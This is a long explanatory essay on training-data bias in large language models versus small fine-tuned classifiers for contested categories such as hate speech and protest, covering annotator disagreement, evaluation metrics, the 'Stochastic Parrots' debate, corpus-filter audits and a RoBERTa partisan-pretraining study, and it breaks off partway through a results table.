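# Training-data bias in large language models and the case for smaller fine-tuned classifiers on contested social categories

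## Contested labels and the two ways of automating them

Text classification means sorting documents into named categories, such as spam and not spam. Social scientists, internet platforms and civil-society groups use it on collections too large for people to read, and many of the categories they care about are political or moral, such as hate speech, antisemitism, partisan news and protest. Two kinds of software now do most of this work. One is the large language model (LLM), a general-purpose text model with billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which receives its task as written instructions. The other is a small fine-tuned model, usually with 100 to 400 million parameters, that has been trained further on labelled examples of one task. Both kinds learned language from huge bodies of text that people wrote for other purposes and that over-represent some views and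 under-represent others. Training-data bias is a systematic tilt in a model's output that comes from this text. Users need to know whether it distorts the labels and which kind of model is then the safer choice.

The question is hard because many of these labels are contested categories: informed people dispute where they apply.

### One post, two defensible labels

Two annotators can both understand this invented comment under a politician's video and still disagree about whether it is hateful: "Three hundred more of them in the old hotel this week. My mum has waited four years for a council flat. Close the border and send them home." One marks it as hateful because it treats a group of people as a nuisance to remove. The other doesn't, reading it as a complaint about housing and border policy with no slur and no claim about what immigrants are like.

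The trouble may lie in the definition. Hate speech has no agreed definition, and the ones in use vary with the research aim, the law and the platform's policy (*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, 2026). In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied German TikTok comments on the accounts of six political parties. They asked whether each comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively, for instance through deportation rhetoric. The invented post counts as anti-immigrant under that rule because of its last three words, but it wouldn't under a rule that requires an insult or a threat.

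Categories that sound more factual have the same problem. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, compared four codebooks for "protest". A codebook is the written definition and rules that annotators or models follow. The conflict dataset ACLED excludes events where the protesters are violent, while the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes them. So the correct label for a sentence about angry youths smashing shop windows depends on the project. In simulations, Halterman and Keith found that an incomplete codebook still biased the final estimate when the model applying it became more accurate.

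Annotators can also disagree under a single definition. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.20 among annotators who judged by personal feeling, 0.15 among those given a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 among those given detailed guidelines. But this last group had learned to apply one particular belief about hate speech, which somebody had to choose.

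Careful instructions do not always produce such high agreement. Hakimi and colleagues' annotators, who answered two questions about each comment, reached a Krippendorff's alpha (a close relative of kappa) of 0.43 on the main batch. A pilot with one all-in-one question had produced a kappa of only 0.175. Most of the remaining disagreement was about whether a comment was hostile, which annotators judge partly by their own attitudes. Much less of it was about whether the comment concerned immigrants.

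Scoring a classifier still requires one answer per post, so dataset makers reduce the annotators' votes on each post to a gold label, which serves as the answer key. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counts 48 that use a simple majority, 27 that bring in additional annotators and 9 that discard posts on which annotators disagreed. Discarding these posts makes the test easier than the actual task. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that in HateXplain, a public dataset of posts marked hateful, offensive or normal, 42.6% of all disagreement is between hateful and offensive, and that two standard models lost over 22 percentage points of accuracy on the disputed posts.

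The classifier itself may also err in one direction, and such errors don't partly cancel in a count as scattered errors do. On comments about border control, each of the four LLM set-ups that Hakimi and colleagues tried flagged between 45 and 63 percentage points more than the human annotators did, apparently because border vocabulary and a negative tone, both present in the invented post, were enough to trigger the label.

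A low score doesn't show whether the model, the gold labels or the codebook is at fault. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) therefore has a reviewer read five to ten documents for each recurring error and compare them with the written rules. If the rules clearly support the gold label, the model is wrong; if they clearly support the model's label, the gold label is wrong. If the rules are ambiguous, the codebook needs repair, and if they never settled the point, someone must make a new substantive decision. In one test case, a codebook on how politicians claim credit for European summits, the written rules were themselves incomplete. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders working from the published document reached only about 0.43. The first team had relied on parts of the definition that weren't in the document, so an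 LLM can't use them either.

### Training a small model for one task

Most small classifiers start from an encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content. The best-known is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google in versions of 110 and 340 million parameters (*BERT*, 2018). Its pretraining, the first stage of learning, used about 3.3 billion words of unlabeled text from books and English Wikipedia. Pretraining picks 15% of the word fragments in a passage, hides most of them, and adjusts the network until it can recover them from the words on both sides.

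Labelled examples of the task come next. Hakimi and colleagues used 3,800 human-labelled comments for training and kept another 1,200, each with several labels, for tuning and testing.

The developer then puts a classification layer on top of the encoder. For a two-label task on the smaller BERT, this layer has 1,536 weights, two for each of the 768 numbers that represent the text. It computes one score per label, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Fine-tuning runs through the labelled examples several times, adjusting the new weights and all 110 million old ones to bring the model's probabilities closer to the human labels. Devlin and colleagues needed at most an hour per task on a single specialised processor. Once trained, the model produces its probabilities in one pass through the network, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026)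 describes, which is why such models are cheap to run on millions of posts.

Finally, someone has to choose a threshold, the probability at which a post is flagged. If the model gives the invented post a 0.62 probability of being hateful, a threshold of 0.5 flags it and a threshold of 0.8 leaves it up. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and the user has to judge which matters more because the training doesn't determine that.

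### Prompting a large model with a codebook

An LLM also begins with pretraining, usually by predicting the next word fragment in a far larger corpus. It then goes through post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning on example tasks and answers written as dialogue, and preference training, which teaches it to favour the answers that human or automated judges preferred. The model can then follow instructions, so a researcher can prompt it for labels without changing its weights. The prompt is called zero-shot if it contains no worked examples and few-shot if it contains a few.

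*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) describes a full prompt, which opens with the task of sorting news stories from Pakistan into twelve kinds of political violence. For every label, the prompt gives a definition, clarifications of what belongs and what doesn't, and examples of each. A riot, for instance, is a violent clash between sizeable groups or a crowd that turns violent, but a clash between students and police belongs under "violent political demonstration". The prompt ends with the document and a reminder to answer with the label alone. A short script then matches the answer to the list of permitted labels.

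LLM labeling is attractive because it costs less. Writing a codebook and training people to use it is expensive, and *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) gives this expense as the reason for having LLMs apply codebooks instead of training a separate model for each coding scheme. Hakimi and colleagues paid $416 for human labels on 5,000 comments and $28 for labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 25,974 comments.

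With an LLM, the researcher gives up some control over which definition is applied. The model may label by the notion of "protest" or "toxic" it learned in training instead of the codebook's definition. The researcher also often has no threshold to adjust, although changing the wording of the prompt has a similar effect. GPT-5.2 marked 21.8% of the comments as anti-immigrant when Hakimi and colleagues asked it their two questions, and 30.2% when they asked for a single overall judgement.

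### Where bias enters

*Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (2019) lists four origins of bias in a trained classifier: the labels, the choice of texts, the representation of language the model starts from, and the fitting process, which can exaggerate an imbalance already in the data. In LLMs, post-training and the prompt are additional origins of bias.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples from four open pretraining collections and found 1.66 to 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the post-training data of one model family, OLMo 3, the ratio was 6.28 for supervised fine-tuning and 4.46 for preference training. Across eight policy issues, the stances in each dataset had an average correlation of 0.88 with the answers of the model trained on it. Because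 each correlation uses only eight points and the study did not experiment on the data, this shows that data and answers lean the same way, but not how far one causes the other. A political leaning on a questionnaire also does not prove that a model mislabels posts.

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) provides evidence against treating the prompt as a full substitute for training. It tested nine LLMs on five datasets of toxic or hateful text. Adding definitions, examples or automatically improved prompts corrected 34.8% of the errors the models made when given only the category's name, and only 20.8% of the errors they made with very high confidence. Prompts can also introduce bias. When definitions were borrowed from other datasets, narrow ones made the models under-flag by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad ones made them over-flag by 9 to 13. The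 models' stated confidence hardly changed, so it can't be used to detect a wrong definition. The models are older and weaker than the best of late 2026, and an "error" here means a departure from gold labels that may themselves be poor.

Small models take most of their bias from the labelled examples. If the annotators over-flag a dialect, fine-tuning teaches the model to do the same. But the encoder has already learned from other text before fine-tuning. BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) reports that ModernBERT, a more recent encoder with 149 or 395 million parameters, was trained on 2 trillion tokens (word fragments) that included web documents. Any comparison of a small fine-tuned model with an LLM is therefore a comparison of two pretrained models that differ in what they were pretrained on, how much of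 it, and how they were trained afterwards.

The two methods also overlap, since an LLM can write the training labels for a small model. Hakimi and colleagues compared 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2 with 3,800 human labels on four encoders. The GPT-5.2 labels produced the better classifier on three, and the human labels did on the fourth. When an LLM writes the labels, any slant it has passes to the small model through them.

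### Precision, recall and the rest

Take 1,000 posts, of which 200 are hateful by their gold labels. The share of posts that carry the label, here 20%, is the prevalence. A confusion matrix counts what Classifier A does with them:

| Gold label | A flags | A does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful (200) | 180 | 20 |
| Not hateful (800) | 100 | 700 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful (180 of 280, or 0.64). Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags (180 of 200, or 0.90). The miss rate is the share of hateful posts that it doesn't flag (20 of 200, or 10%). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags (100 of 800, or 12.5%).

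F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Classifier A's F1 is 0.75 for "hateful" and 0.92 for "not hateful", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.84. Some researchers instead average precision and recall over the classes and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages, which gives 0.85 here. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) shows that this variant can give heavily biased classifiers misleadingly high scores and recommends averaging the F1 scores instead.

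Now give the same posts to Classifier B:

| Gold label | B flags | B does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful (200) | 135 | 65 |
| Not hateful (800) | 25 | 775 |

| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| F1 (hateful) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| False-alarm rate | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 32.5% |
| Share of posts flagged | 28% | 16% |

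A and B have the same F1 score but err in opposite directions. A silences 100 people who did nothing wrong, while B misses a third of the hateful posts. F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of flagged posts and hateful posts. A wrong flag and a missed post each add one to that sum, so F1 does not distinguish between them. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) makes the general point that macro-F1 does not depend on how a class's errors divide into false positives and false negatives.

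This happens with real classifiers. Encoders that Hakimi and colleagues trained on labels from Qwen3.5, an open LLM, had about the same macro-F1 as encoders trained on human labels, but they made 3.2 false alarms for every miss, compared with 2.1 for the encoders trained on human labels.

Differences in prevalence can also distort a comparison. Suppose Classifier A is used on a platform where 2% of posts are hateful, with the same false-alarm and miss rates as before. Among 10,000 posts, it catches 180 of the 200 hateful ones and flags 1,225 harmless ones. Its precision drops from 0.64 to 0.13 only because hateful posts are rarer. Real test sets differ about this much. In those that Casanova and colleagues used, the share of positive posts ranged from 5.8% to 42.5%.

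### What "more reliable" can mean

Most comparisons treat the model that agrees more with the gold labels, usually measured by F1 or macro-F1, as the more reliable one. This agreement is easy to measure, but it is only as useful as the labels are good. It may be close to what matters for a platform that enforces its own written policy with trained annotators. When the gold label is a 2–1 vote among crowdworkers, a higher score can mean that the model more closely reproduces the judgment of the two who agreed.

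Reliability can also mean that errors are spread evenly across groups. A classifier with an excellent F1 may produce most of its false positives on one dialect, or miss hatred of one minority more often than hatred of another, and checking for this requires separate error rates for each group. For example, Ceron and colleagues sorted training documents by political leaning using two mid-sized LLMs in combination, which they chose after fine-tuned encoders performed poorly on their documents. On a test set of news articles, the combined classifier identified 75% of right-leaning articles and 59% of left-leaning ones.

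A researcher may care less about any single label than about the conclusion drawn from all of them. Someone estimating how much of the invented platform is hateful would report 28% with Classifier A and 16% with Classifier B, when the true share is 20%. An estimated trend over time might still be correct if these errors stayed constant, but not if false alarms rose whenever border control was in the news. Label errors can therefore overturn a study's finding even when the classifier scores well. How much they matter depends on the finding. Ceron and colleagues concluded that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones. A classifier that overlooks left-leaning texts makes that gap look smaller than it is, provided it mislabels neutral documents as left-leaning and right-leaning equally often. The same errors would have undermined a finding that the corpus was balanced.

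## The argument of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021)

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a conference paper published that March, made the best-known argument that more web text does not make a model fairer. It reviewed the risks of building ever larger language models, a trend then about three years old. Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major were linguists at the University of Washington. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", had been researchers at Google, and both said that the company had fired them. Bender (2026) recalls in *Stochastic Parrots* that their departures made the paper an enormous news story.

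The paper also covers energy use, the cost of research, and machine-written text that readers mistake for a person's words. Its title comes from this last topic. A "stochastic parrot" strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. The section on training data is the one that matters for labelling, and the four authors based it on other researchers' studies.

### Premises and conclusion

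Laid out in steps, the argument about training data runs roughly like this:

1. Web text over-represents the views of people who already have social power. Each stage between the public and the finished corpus (getting online, staying on a platform, having one's pages crawled, passing the filters) loses more of everyone else.
2. A model trained on such text picks up its associations and may strengthen them.
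3. The text is fixed when developers collect it, while social norms go on changing.
4. Tests of the finished model can't find all the resulting biases, and a very large corpus is too big to document afterwards.
5. So developers should not count on size to bring in diverse views. They should choose text deliberately, budget for documentation from the start, and collect no more than they can document.

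Bender and colleagues call the over-represented views "hegemonic", meaning the views of a society's dominant groups. Their conclusion is advice about building datasets, which matters for labels only if the first two premises hold. Most of the later evidence concerns the first premise.

### From the public to the corpus

Younger people and residents of developed countries are online more than others, so they write more of what a crawler can collect. Drawing on popular sites narrows the group of writers further. OpenAI assembled the training text for its 2019 model GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 Pew survey, 67% of US Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys found that only 8.8 to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors were women or girls.

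These figures describe people, and they are less direct evidence about the training text than they seem, because a Reddit link usually leads to a page that someone else wrote. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training text. One percent of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the three largest suppliers were the BBC, the Guardian and the Washington Post. So young men chose many of the links, but professional journalists, who are also a narrow group, wrote much of the text.

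Web training data is also skewed geographically. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a public collection of 365 million English web pages used to train several large models. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) located the servers for a sample of its pages and found that 51.3% were in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03%, though both have very large English-speaking populations. Server location is a rough measure of where pages come from, since many sites rent space abroad, but the error would have to be very large to explain these gaps.

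People who do get online may leave platforms where they are harassed. Bender and colleagues cite ethnographic work on Twitter that documented cases where the platform suspended people who had received death threats but not the accounts that sent the threats. Trans people, immigrants, sex workers and disabled people were among those reporting harassment. If they leave, the platform becomes less welcoming to others like them, and the next crawl contains fewer of their posts. This evidence establishes that the mechanism exists, but not how much text is missing as a result.

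People who leave may set up their own forums and blogs, but crawlers find pages by following links, so they are less likely to reach sites that few others link to. The paper's example is a community of older bloggers in the United States and Britain who write about ageism. Their discussions are rich, but few other sites link to them.

Finally, developers filter the crawled pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI selected pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, using a classifier trained to recognise pages that resemble Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and books. The C4 dataset excludes every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex. Bender and colleagues expected this word list to weaken the influence of online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people. They also noted that nobody had measured what else the GPT-3 filter removed.

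### What the filters removed

Researchers have since measured both kinds of filter. The word list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages from C4. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. By the estimate of a classifier that infers dialect from word use, the list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Mentions of sexual orientation also raised the chance of removal more than mentions of race or ethnicity did. But when the researchers read a small sample of removed pages containing "lesbian" or "gay", they judged only 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be inoffensive, so most of those removals were of the kind the list's users intended.

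The 42% figure depends on the dialect classifier, and a later check casts doubt on it. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same classifier on 12 open corpora. Their counts for C4 with and without the word list imply a similar loss, about 37%. Three native speakers of African American Language then read 1,054 of the C4 texts that the classifier had picked out. They found features of the language in 44.7% of the texts that the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. The word list clearly removes a much larger share of pages with this vocabulary than of other pages, but its effect on the everyday writing of Black Americans is uncertain.

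The text that passes the filters may also represent speakers of African American Language badly. The readers thought 51% of the filtered C4 texts that showed features of the language were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from corporate social media accounts imitating the style. About 12% of the filtered texts that the classifier had labelled as African American Language overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. Counting documents would not reveal these problems.

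Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity or quality on web text. Thirteen gave lower average scores to text classified as African American Language than to text classified as White Mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions had been trained with Wikipedia as a model of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia has a narrow group of contributors. The comparison again relied on the dialect classifier, so it has the same weakness as the estimate for C4.

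The GPT-3 filter had a different bias. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. Articles scored higher if the school was large or stood in a wealthier, more educated or more urban area. Each effect was modest. Doubling local home values raised a school's average score by one percentage point, as did a 17-point rise in the share of adults with a college degree. All the school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had much larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points above pieces about food. News outlets with good and bad records for accuracy received similar scores, so the filter's measure of "quality" reflected formal prose on public affairs more than truth.

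Two recent audits looked at the people a text mentions instead of the people who write it. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, collected 72,659 sentences from Common Crawl that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The rates were 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men. Because every sentence in the set had already triggered some filter, these percentages don't measure how often the list would remove an ordinary sentence about a trans person. A second word list, of slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones.

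The same team asked two linguistics students which of 500 sentences they would remove, and the students would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. But the sample over-represented sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The students also agreed only moderately with each other about what to remove (Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure like Fleiss', was 0.46), so that label is itself contested.

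Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found that one filter can remove a larger share of the mentions of women while another removes a larger share of the mentions of men. In a Common Crawl sample, the C4 word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. A quality filter that compares pages with Reddit-linked text removed 33.1% for women and 44.6% for men. Because the quality filter removes so much more, applying both would probably leave a corpus in which women make up a larger share of the people mentioned than before.

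The premise about filtering therefore holds up well for word lists. For quality filters, it holds for some groups but not others, and a developer can't tell which without measuring.

### Which views gain

Bender and colleagues also write that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training data than in the general population. Their evidence is mostly about who takes part online, plus counts of documents from bad sources, such as the 63,000 from banned Reddit communities and 272,000 from unreliable news sites in GPT-2's training data. These counts prove that the material is present, but Bender and colleagues don't compare it with the population's views, which they would need to do to prove that it is over-represented.

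The tilt seems to go the other way on party politics. Gururangan and colleagues cite survey figures in which 43% of Reddit users called themselves liberal and 19% conservative, and the rebuilt GPT-3 filter tended to give higher scores to school newspapers from Democratic-leaning counties. Ceron and colleagues also found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every training set they sampled.

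The two findings can both be true, because a corpus may lean left on taxes and immigration and still contain more contempt for disabled people, or fewer texts by Black authors, than a representative sample would. Predicting a classifier's errors therefore requires asking about a particular group or issue, since "hegemonic" covers too many things.

### From the text to the model

The second premise, that models absorb the associations in their training text, had support before 2021. Bender and colleagues cite a study in which BERT linked phrases about people with disabilities to more negative words. In other studies they cite, BERT, GPT and GPT-2 showed more bias against people who belong to several marginalised groups than one would expect from combining the biases against each group. Many of the researchers they cite attributed such results to the training data.

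Showing that a model is biased is not enough to attribute the bias to its training data. Dodge and colleagues tried to trace one bias to its source. They gave 294,000 questions about pairs of ethnic groups to UnifiedQA. This question-answering model was fine-tuned from T5, which Google had pretrained on C4. A typical question described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman and asked which was a bad driver, though the text gave no evidence either way. The model tended to choose "Jewish" for the favourable answers and "Arab" for the unfavourable ones.

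C4 had a matching pattern. In paragraphs that mentioned Jewish people, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs that mentioned Arabs. The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera, which suggests that a developer could change it by choosing different sources. But the researchers did not retrain the model on different text to see whether its answers changed, and they say they have not shown a causal link. UnifiedQA had already been fine-tuned, so the result does suggest that fine-tuning a model for a task does not always remove such an association.

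### Value lock

The third premise is that social movements change how people talk about a subject, partly by contesting its vocabulary, and that a technology built on a language model can keep an older, less inclusive understanding in use after society's understanding has changed. The paper calls this "value lock".

The paper uses Wikipedia's coverage of Black Lives Matter as an example. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and also created and revised articles about earlier incidents. A model trained on a copy of Wikipedia from before the movement would have learned about the same incidents from thinner articles with fewer connections between them. Movements that get little press coverage may not appear in the training text at all, and coverage that favours dramatic or violent events distorts the picture of peaceful ones. These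 problems matter for anyone classifying news reports about protest.

Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their biggest models often enough to keep up with language change. That forecast now looks wrong, since LLM developers regularly replace their models. Value lock may now be a greater risk for small models than for large ones. Researchers still use BERT, whose pretraining text dates from 2018 or earlier, and fine-tuning on recent labels updates only what those labels cover.

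### Bias audits and documentation debt

Bender and colleagues give three reasons why developers who rely only on auditing the finished model will miss some of its biases. First, auditors usually use automatic measures of toxicity or sentiment, which are themselves biased. The Perspective toxicity model, for example, rated sentences as more toxic when they named marginalised groups. Second, auditors must decide beforehand which groups to check, and most have started from categories protected by US law, which may not be the ones that matter elsewhere. Third, people may disagree about what should be measured. Men and women, for example, differ in what they regard as sexual harassment online, so any algorithmic definition of it will fit only some people's views.

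This last point applies to every classifier of a contested category, whatever its size. It is also the closest the paper comes to discussing the problem of gold labels.

If tests of the model can't be exhaustive, someone has to know what is in the data. A dataset has "documentation debt" when it is undocumented and too large to document after the fact. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" proposes including documentation in the budget for building a dataset, and stopping collection when that budget runs out.

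The phrase "too large" deserves some scepticism. Dodge and colleagues documented a good deal about C4, a corpus of 156 billion tokens that others had built, by counting its sources, sampling its pages and comparing versions with and without the word list. They acknowledge that they examined only some of the possible problems, but their work shows that sampling can answer many questions about a corpus no one could read in full.

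Researchers need access to training data to examine it, and that access has become scarcer. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and describe how developers became more open after 2021, then less so. For ten model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of how the developers had filtered harmful content. Google's report on its Gemma models gave only a generic description. For a researcher choosing an LLM as an annotator, secrecy is now a bigger obstacle than the size of the corpus.

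### The objection about size

The paper's title asks whether language models can be too big. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who endorsed most of the paper's content, replied within days of its final version that this was the wrong question. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), he argued that none of the paper's concerns is really about model size, because a small model can also learn from bad data, repeat stereotypes, and be inefficient or hard to interpret. He thought the framing was harmful because people might conclude that small models are safe.

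According to Goldberg, Gebru replied on social media that the paper counts the size of the training data as part of the size of the model. Goldberg found this usage strange. He wrote that even if he accepted it, the paper showed only that a large amount of text doesn't guarantee diversity, not that a large amount is harmful.

The figures in the paper's own table of large models help to separate the two kinds of size:

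| Model | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 16 GB |
| BERT | 340 million | 16 GB |
| RoBERTa (large) | 355 million | 161 GB |
| T-NLG | 17 billion | 174 GB |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 570 GB |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 745 GB |
| Switch-C | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB |

RoBERTa has only slightly more parameters than BERT, but its developers trained it on ten times as much text. Microsoft's T-NLG has 48 times as many parameters as RoBERTa but was trained on almost the same amount of text.

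Goldberg is right about most of the argument, because the narrowing of web text, the learned associations and the limits of audits don't depend on the number of parameters. But he overstates the point, since documentation gets harder as the text grows and retraining gets more expensive as the model grows. The difficulty of documentation is the best reply to his claim that the paper gives no reason why a corpus could be too big. Bender and colleagues also cite evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to attacks that extract personal information from their training data.

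A commenter on Goldberg's post added that larger models are harder to interpret. Even a linear model, usually the easiest kind to understand, becomes hard to interpret with a billion parameters, and many researchers lack the hardware to study the largest models. These are good reasons to prefer a smaller model when its performance is similar, but they aren't evidence that a larger model's labels are more biased.

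Goldberg also complained that the paper takes a political position on how models should speak without saying so. He argued that a model may legitimately reflect language as people use it, including slurs, because a model trained without slurs can't recognise them when asked to detect toxic posts. Stranisci and Hardmeier report supporting evidence from Longpre and colleagues (2024), who found that removing toxic text from pretraining data made toxicity classification worse.

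Several readers replied, fairly it seems, that Goldberg had misread the paper, which describes the risks of a model producing abusive or biased text but does not prescribe a vocabulary. Bender and colleagues also criticise word-list filters for removing texts in which people reclaim slurs, so the two sides are closer on this point than the exchange suggests. They still disagree about where to intervene. Goldberg preferred to correct bias in the particular application, whereas Bender and colleagues wanted developers to begin with the training data.

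Later debate has mostly been about the parrot metaphor. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, rejects the claim that LLMs work without reference to meaning but accepts many of the paper's concerns about training and use. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates several claims that people make in the paper's name and finds some refuted and others still sound. Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, defends the phrase as a warning against inferring intelligence from fluent language. Whether a model understands language is a separate question from whether its training text was skewed. An LLM might follow a codebook's reasoning well and still label one group's speech hostile more readily than another's.

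Bender (2025), a co-author of the paper, repeated its criticism of training data in lecture slides, writing that the datasets are full of hegemonic viewpoints and come with little or no documentation.

### What the argument implies for classifiers

Only one paragraph of the paper deals directly with harm from classifiers. In it, Bender and colleagues argue that a language model's biases can affect the decisions of a text classification system that uses it, and that this is especially pernicious because neither the user nor the people concerned can easily see it. They ran no classification experiment and do not claim that small models label better than large ones.

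"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" includes BERT in its definition of a language model, and its table of large models lists both BERT and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Researchers now offer models of this kind as the small alternative. According to the paper, compressed models still rely on large quantities of data.

The pretraining text of small models has also passed through many of the same stages. BERT's Wikipedia text came from mostly male contributors, and its books were 7,185 self-published novels. RoBERTa was also trained on OpenWebText, the replica of the Reddit-linked corpus. Newer encoders have closed much of the gap in dataset size. ModernBERT was trained on 2 trillion tokens, about five times the roughly 400 billion that Dodge and colleagues give for GPT-3's filtered Common Crawl data. Preferring small models therefore no longer means preferring small datasets,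 and it may never have meant that.

The paper presents fine-tuning as a possible remedy for value lock, provided that someone carefully selects suitable text and tests whether the model has learned the newer framing of the subject. These conditions are easier to meet with a small classifier than with a web corpus. A research team can read all 3,800 comments that Hakimi and colleagues used for training, record who labelled them and under which rules, and replace them when the category changes, but it can't do the same for the encoder's pretraining text.

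Another commenter on Goldberg's post pointed out that a small, carefully chosen dataset has its own weaknesses. It may contain almost nothing about small groups. The commenter's example was a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, which can hardly represent the country's 60,000 or so Sorbs, a Slavic minority. Selecting data by hand can also replace the web's biases with the researcher's. Both problems can affect the labelled examples used to train a hate-speech classifier, where a few thousand posts may include only a handful about any one minority.

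The paper leaves open how much of the skew in pretraining text survives fine-tuning and changes the labels a classifier assigns, and corpus audits can't settle this. To find out, researchers have to vary the pretraining text while keeping the model's size and the labelled examples the same.

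## RoBERTa trained on partisan text: from training data to labels

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) studied RoBERTa, an encoder that resembles BERT but was trained on ten times as much text. They trained copies of RoBERTa further on left-leaning or right-leaning text and measured how each copy's political leaning changed. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same labelled examples of hate speech and misinformation, with the same settings, so differences between the classifiers should come from the partisan text.

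### Moving the model's political score

The team built six corpora of left, centre and right text, three from news sites and three from Reddit. They sorted the news articles using ratings from AllSides, a company that grades the slant of US outlets, and took lists of left- and right-leaning Reddit communities from earlier research. To avoid creating hateful models, they removed text that a hate-speech classifier marked as potentially hateful. The left and right Reddit corpora had roughly 35 and 47 million tokens, a tiny fraction of RoBERTa's original 161 GB of training text.

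The researchers measured political leaning with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The website turns the answers into an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). RoBERTa can't hold a conversation, so they gave it each statement followed by a sentence with a gap, "I ___ with this statement". They compared the probabilities it gave to words like "agree" and "support" with those for words like "disagree" and "oppose". A difference of more than 0.3 counted as a strong answer.

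Training on left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved the social score by 1.60 points, compared with 0.64 for news text, but news text had the larger effect on the economic score. Training for longer and on more partisan text did not push the model to the ends of the scale.

### Nearly equal overall scores

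Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions of it to detect hate speech and misinformation. The hate-speech dataset had 76,736 posts for training and 63,952 for testing, about 30% of them hateful. The misinformation dataset came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class, so a classifier that always chose the more common label would score only 50%.

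| Further pretraining | Hate speech, balanced accuracy | Hate speech, F1 | Misinformation, balanced accuracy | Misinformation, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.74 | 81.15 | 88.80 | 88.37 |
| Left news | 88.75 | 81.44 | 88.61 | 88.15 |
| Left Reddit | 88.78 | 81.77 | 87.84 | 87.25 |
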